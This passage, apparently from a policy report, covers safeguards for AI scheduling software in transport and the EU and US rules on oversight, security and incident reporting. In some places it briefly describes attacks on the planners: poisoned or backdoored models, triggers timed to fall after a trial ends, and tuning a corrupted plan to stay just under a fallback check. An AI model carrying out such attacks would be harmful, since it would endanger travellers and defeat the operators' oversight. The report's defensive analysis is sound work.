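A simple second scheduler limits the harm from a corrupted model or a changed setting. Suppose a first-come, first-served program produces a plan with 500 weighted minutes of delay, and the AI normally achieves 400. A separate program calculates the cost of both plans with the approved weights, and the railway uses the better one:

cost = min(C_AI, C_simple)

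If someone corrupts the AI so that its plan would cause 900 minutes of delay, the railway runs the simple plan, which would cause 500. An attacker who knows that the railway compares the two plans can aim for 499 minutes, but that removes only the AI's advantage of about 100 minutes.

This protection depends on correct data. If both schedulers and the cost calculation use the same false arrival time, the worse plan can come out ahead in the comparison. The two schedulers also need different code and separate copies of the settings. Britain's flight-planning backup failed in 2023 because it ran the same program as the main system.

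The railway has to maintain two programs, but it gets a fallback that runs every day. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds at which operations return to a system without AI. Leyli-abadi and colleagues similarly want staff to be able to return to a lower level of automation after a fault. The fallback will often be less efficient. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that replacing a robot's risky action with a proven one keeps the robot safe but may make it perform worse.

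### Keeping planning away from protection

Network separation stops an intruder in the planning system from reaching an interlocking or a controller's radar display. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend pushing data from the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into that network. Where data has to reach a business network, they prefer one-way transfers through an intermediate store that logs what passes through.

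A one-way link suits a system that only forecasts traffic. Software that sets routes has to send messages back, so engineers need a return channel that accepts only a few kinds, such as a request for a particular route. The interlocking then checks each request as usual.

Separation makes remote maintenance harder and can delay data. An engineer's laptop or a shared update service can still carry malicious software across the gap. A false plan can also cross it if someone accepts the plan and carries it out.

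Data that leaves the control network needs protection too. The CISA guidance warns that attackers can use a central collection of operating data to plan a more precise attack.

### Signed updates and older models

A digital signature stops an operator from installing a fake or altered update. The supplier uses a secret key to produce a short code from the file, and the operator's computer checks that code with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the file since the supplier signed it.

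A signature proves where a file came from but not that it is sound. If an attacker corrupts the model before the supplier signs it, the signature will still be valid. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update came from the company itself, so a signature would not have stopped it. CISA and its partners also advise operators to ask suppliers for a list of software components and for details of where their AI models run.

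If a bad update gets through, staff can return to an earlier model. The guidance recommends keeping a "known good state" so that operators know when to restore a backup. For a scheduler, that state should include the settings and training data as well as the model.

Restoring an earlier model works only if that model predates the attack. The slow attack on the busy junction described earlier could escape detection for about 100 days, so a railway that kept only 30 days of backups might restore a poisoned model. An older model may be clean but unsuited to the current timetable. Retraining it can be slow because, as Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note, engineers may also have to revise the documented conditions for which they approved it.

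### Introducing the software in stages

Staged deployment limits how many people a hidden fault can affect. CISA and its partners advise starting on test equipment, moving to more realistic systems outside live operation, and only then testing in production. A railway could next have the scheduler make recommendations that nobody acts on, then let it advise dispatchers in one area.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues would give a control-room tool more autonomy only after it had proved reliable, robust and easy to explain. They base this judgement partly on a tool for power grids, and they do not measure how many faults this gradual approach catches.

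If a railway first introduces an AI system in one of 20 equal areas, a fault initially affects about 5% of its traffic. This staged approach delays the benefits, and a short trial can miss a backdoor. If the trigger occurs on one day in 200, a 30-day trial has a 14% chance of including it (1 − 0.995^30), while a full year has an 84% chance. Neither trial will detect a backdoor that an attacker has set to trigger on a date after the trial ends.

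### What machines and people each catch

Automatic checks can test every plan against known rules at any hour. People may notice a plan that follows the rules but makes no sense. Lecomte and Germain divide the work in the same way, with a checker that finds formal errors and engineers who look for rules and results that do not match the intent of the specification.

Automatic checks can also make human approval more useful by selecting which recommendations a person reviews. In the earlier example, a dispatcher reviewed 100,000 recommendations, 100 of them bad, and only 1.4% of the dispatcher's rejections were right. Suppose automatic checks hold 500 of those recommendations for review, including 40 of the bad ones. With the same error rates, the dispatcher rejects 28 bad recommendations and 23 sound ones, so 55% of rejections are right. But the other 60 bad recommendations never reach the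 dispatcher, so it would be worth also sending the dispatcher a random sample of the recommendations that pass the checks.

A planner looking through such a sample might notice a ship full of refrigerated fruit heading for a berth without power sockets for its containers. The berth is long and deep enough, so no existing rule forbids the plan. The port can then write a rule against sending refrigerated containers to berths without sockets, and the checker can apply it to every later plan.

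## What do laws and regulators require?

In the European Union, most large railways, airports and ports must protect their planning software against attack, report serious incidents and prepare for outages. They may not have to let a person override an AI planner, because the EU's detailed rule on human oversight of AI probably does not cover most planning systems. The United States has security rules for railways and ports but no comparable law on oversight.

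This section draws on legal texts and official guidance. The EU's rules for high-risk AI do not apply until December 2027, so how they would treat a train scheduler or a berth planner is still open to interpretation.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its most detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

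- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Another article requires operators to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover much of what a person needs to override the software effectively, but they set no minimum time for a decision and do not expressly require an independent source of information. A dispatcher could have a reject button, good training and a warning about automation bias, and still see the same false arrival time as the software. A regulator might decide that detecting anomalies requires independent data, but the wording does not settle the question.

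### Does the oversight rule cover a scheduler?

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is for its use to appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The list's infrastructure entry, quoted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not name railways, aviation or ports. The term "digital infrastructure" does not cover them either, because *Recital 55* ties it to a list in another directive, which covers services such as data centres and internet exchanges.

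While the AI Act was being drafted, members of the European Parliament worked on a separate category for road, rail and air traffic management, according to Digital Watch's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure*. Of the three, the final entry includes only road traffic.

A scheduler might not qualify as high-risk even if the entry named railways. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives AI that adjusts traffic lights as an example of a high-risk system, but excludes AI that analyses traffic to improve its flow, because that software does not directly change how traffic is managed. The Commission also excludes AI that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid, although it accepts that a wrong forecast could affect the supply. The same reasoning would probably exclude a congestion forecast like the one from the FAA's SMART.

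The second route is through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent conformity assessment. In July 2026 the EU narrowed this route with the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Software used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency or automation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

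That exception matters for planning systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published before the amendment, illustrate it with two home heating programs. One makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently. If its failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire, the program is a safety component even though its purpose is efficiency. The other chooses when to heat the house, and its failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

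A train scheduler resembles the second program as long as the interlocking works. An air traffic planner is harder to classify, because it can send more aircraft into a sector than the controllers can comfortably handle. The draft guidelines require more than a theoretical possibility of danger, and they exclude financial loss and minor service degradation. They do not specify how to treat a nationwide stoppage, which is a major disruption but may not injure anyone. The Commission's traffic-light examples mention gridlock that obstructs ambulances, so a supplier could not safely assume that disruption never counts as a danger.

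Even a scheduler that passed this test might not be covered by the oversight rule. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the laws on marine equipment and rail interoperability in Section B. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* applies only a few of the Act's articles to high-risk AI in Section B products, and the articles on oversight and robustness are not among them. The EU must, however, take the oversight and robustness requirements into account when it writes new rules under the sector's own laws. The aviation entry in Section B is narrower and concerns drones, but the same duty applies to rules on AI safety components elsewhere in aviation. The Omnibus extended that duty to seven more articles of the aviation law.

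Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. A scheduler that only proposes plans for a person to approve would therefore, in principle, be classified the same way as one that acts directly for the same purpose. Yet the Commission excludes one grid-warning tool partly because it "does not act on itself" and only informs the control room, so whether a system acts directly may still matter in practice.

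### Later dates and older software

The Omnibus also postponed the rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by product law. One reason was a lack of technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards the Act relies on, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

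Older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. One early installation exempts later copies of the same model. If a supplier installed a high-risk planner at one private port in July 2028, it could sell the unchanged product to 20 more ports without meeting the new requirements. Schedulers need regular retraining as timetables and traffic change, and it is unclear when retraining counts as a significant change.

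### What the sectors require of human authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards AI rules for a transport sector. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on levels of human authority it had set out earlier:

| Level | Who decides | Example from transport planning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software informs or advises, and a person decides | A tool that recommends a reroute |
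| 2 | A person and the software share the work, and the software may act under human direction or supervision | A tool that sends out reroutes while a planner watches and can step in |
| 3 | The software decides and acts with little or no supervision | A tool that reroutes flights by itself |

The proposal covers the first two levels and models trained on fixed data. It leaves reinforcement learning for later, so an AI planner that learned in a simulator, as Flatland's agents do, would fall outside it. The levels describe formal authority, and a human planner who must supervise hundreds of changes an hour at level 2 may have less real control than that level implies.

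In the United States, the FAA needs no outside certificate to use a flow-planning tool such as SMART. Its air traffic branch assesses the risks of changes to its own systems, and a separate office within the FAA oversees that branch. Lawmakers asked whether the agency had completed its safety assessment because no other regulator would have done one.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has been writing a safety code for autonomous ships. Under its 2025 timetable, a voluntary version was due for adoption in May 2026 and a binding one is to take effect in January 2032. The draft keeps a human master responsible for every ship, though the master may work ashore. It applies to ships, so it gives port staff no power over software that assigns berths.

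Railways have no similar set of AI levels. They rely on general rules for assessing changes that might affect safety.

### Protection against attack

Article 15 of the AI Act best fits the attacks described earlier. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their working life. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against data poisoning, corrupted ready-made models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Omnibus kept that wording but added that a high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A supplier could therefore comply with that part without showing separately how well its scheduler withstands a falsified arrival time, unless the standards for the Cyber Resilience Act require such a test.

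Even if schedulers are not high-risk, their operators must still follow NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. It covers railway companies, track managers, airlines, airports, air traffic control, ports and vessel traffic services, though mostly only those above a minimum size. These organisations must manage risks to their computer systems, including risks from suppliers, and control who has access. Their senior managers must approve the measures. For the most important companies, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

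NIS2 would require a port to secure the accounts that someone could use to send false arrival times. It does not specifically require the port to test how its AI planner responds to a false time sent from a genuine account. A careful risk assessment should include that test, but an auditor who follows a general checklist could miss it.

Additional EU rules, known as Part-IS, require aviation organisations to find and manage information-security risks that could affect aviation safety. The rules have applied to aircraft manufacturers and airports since October 2025, and to airlines and air traffic services since February 2026. An attack that only delayed flights might fall outside Part-IS, although NIS2 would still apply.

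American rules also differ by sector. The US Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule took effect on 16 July 2025 and covers American-flagged ships and many port facilities. Their owners must appoint a cybersecurity officer and submit a security plan by July 2027. For railways, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has issued temporary directives since 2021 and renewed them repeatedly. The larger railways they cover must separate their networks so that operational equipment can keep working safely if an intruder gets into the office computers. In November 2024 the TSA proposed a permanent rule to replace the directives.

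### Who has to be told?

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 hours, final report a month later |
| Part-IS | An incident or weakness that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety | 72 hours |
| US Coast Guard rule | A reportable cyber incident | Without delay |
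| TSA rail directives | A cybersecurity incident | 24 hours |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Usually 15 days, or two days for infrastructure |

NIS2 does not require an incident to be deliberate, so a fault like the one that stopped Germany's trains in June 2026 could count as one. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower, because it includes disruption to critical infrastructure only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. A two-hour stoppage is serious for passengers but not irreversible.

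These deadlines help authorities notice a wider attack, but they fall too late to help other operators on the day. When Britain's flight-planning software failed in 2023, the last restrictions ended less than ten hours later, so a report sent after 24 hours would have come too late for an airline deciding which flights to cancel. Early warnings between companies depend more on their contracts and working procedures.

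The deadline also starts only when the operator becomes aware of the incident, and the slow attack on the busy junction could go unnoticed for about 100 days.

### Working without the software

NIS2 requires operators to plan for continuity, including backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. EU rules also require air traffic services to have contingency plans. These rules don't set a minimum share of traffic that staff must be able to handle by hand, or a time limit for starting to do so. A port that could release half its usual number of containers by hand and one that could release a twentieth might both have acceptable plans.

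A general law could hardly set one figure for fallback capacity that suits both an airport check-in hall and an automated container yard, but a regulator could still ask each operator to measure how much its own fallback can handle. The Coast Guard rule comes closer by requiring two cybersecurity drills and a larger exercise each year. However, staff can practise phone calls and passwords in a drill without anyone measuring how many trucks get through the gate.

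### An advisory train scheduler in Germany

Suppose a German track operator introduces an AI scheduler in 2029. The scheduler recommends the order of trains, a dispatcher accepts or rejects each recommendation, and the interlocking still checks every route.

NIS2, which Germany put into national law in December 2025, requires the operator to secure the scheduler, consider the risks from its supplier, plan for an outage and report a serious incident to the federal cybersecurity office within 24 hours.

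The AI Act's oversight rule probably does not apply to the scheduler, because Annex III does not list railways and the scheduler's purpose is efficiency. Even if its failure could endanger people and it formed part of a regulated rail product, Section B of Annex I would leave the detailed requirements to rail law.

Under the EU's common method for assessing railway risks, the operator first decides whether a planned change could affect safety. If so, it judges whether the change is significant from the consequences of a failure, how new and complex the technology is, how easily staff can monitor and reverse the change, and what else has changed recently. A significant change requires a full risk assessment and an independent assessor.

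The operator can reasonably argue that an advisory tool behind a working interlocking is not significant. That argument is weaker if the scheduler will also be used when the signals have failed and staff are authorising trains by hand. It would be weaker still if the railway later let the software send its requests straight to the signalling.

### A direct-acting berth planner in an EU port

Suppose a large port in the EU buys a planner that assigns berths and sends instructions to cranes and trucks without a person approving each one. The port has the same basic duties under NIS2 as the railway. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will also apply to much of the software sold in the EU, so the supplier would probably have to fix weaknesses and provide security updates.

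The AI Act's infrastructure entry does not name ports. The marine equipment law concerns equipment on ships, and the IMO's code does not cover the quay. Machinery law is the most promising way to cover a port's AI planner, because cranes are machines. The planner might be a safety component if a faulty instruction from it could make a crane move dangerously, but it probably isn't one if the crane has separate controls that block dangerous movements.

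The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, so the AI Act's oversight rule will not apply directly to cranes either. Instead, the EU must have health and safety requirements for high-risk AI that reflect those in the AI Act in force under the machinery law by 2 August 2028.

| Duty | Advisory train scheduler, Germany | Direct-acting berth planner, EU port |
|---|---|---|
| Human override | Probably no specific AI duty, but rail safety rules apply if the change affects safety | Stop controls on the machines, but probably no duty to provide one for the planner |
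| Cybersecurity | NIS2 | NIS2, and product security rules for much commercial software from December 2027 |
| Incident reporting | Early warning within 24 hours | Early warning within 24 hours |
| Fallback | Continuity plan, no minimum capacity | Continuity plan, no minimum capacity |

Machinery law already requires emergency stops on most machines, so staff can halt a crane that is about to hit someone. But stopping individual cranes does not stop a planner that is sending 20 ships to the wrong berths. The port may have good commercial reasons to provide a way to stop the planner, but it probably has no specific legal duty to. The law mainly covers physical danger, and a planner's failures mainly cause delay. Although the planner has more authority than a system that only gives advice, it is therefore subject to no stronger oversight rule.

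### One set of duties or several?

The EU gives several reasons for leaving transport AI to sector rules. Aviation already has its own regulators and certification procedures, and the Omnibus is meant to avoid interfering with them. Applying two laws to the same machine can duplicate tests and paperwork. The EU also feared that an unclear definition of a safety component would make too many systems high-risk. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the resulting infrastructure category a "narrow gateway".

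There are also practical reasons to let sector regulators set the rules on human approval, since they are more likely to know how much time each job allows. A pilot should start responding to an instruction from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, within about five seconds, while a flight planner may have a week to review a schedule. A single rule for both would be dangerous for the pilot or meaningless for the planner.

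Critics of separate rules can reply that the same attacks can work across sectors. A false arrival time distorts a berth plan in much the same way as a train schedule, and one supplier may serve both ports and railways. Sectors also get rules at different times. Aviation has draft levels of authority for AI, while a port can buy a planner that acts directly before anyone has written rules for it.

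NIS2 suggests that common and sector-specific rules can work together. It gives railways, airports and ports the same basic security duties and reporting deadlines, and lets stricter sector rules add to them. A common duty on AI planners could work similarly. It might require every operator to name a person who can stop the planner, give that person some data the planner does not use, and test the arrangement. Each sector's regulator could then decide how quickly the person must be able to act. The drawback is delay, as Germany's NIS2 law came into force more than a year after the EU's deadline.
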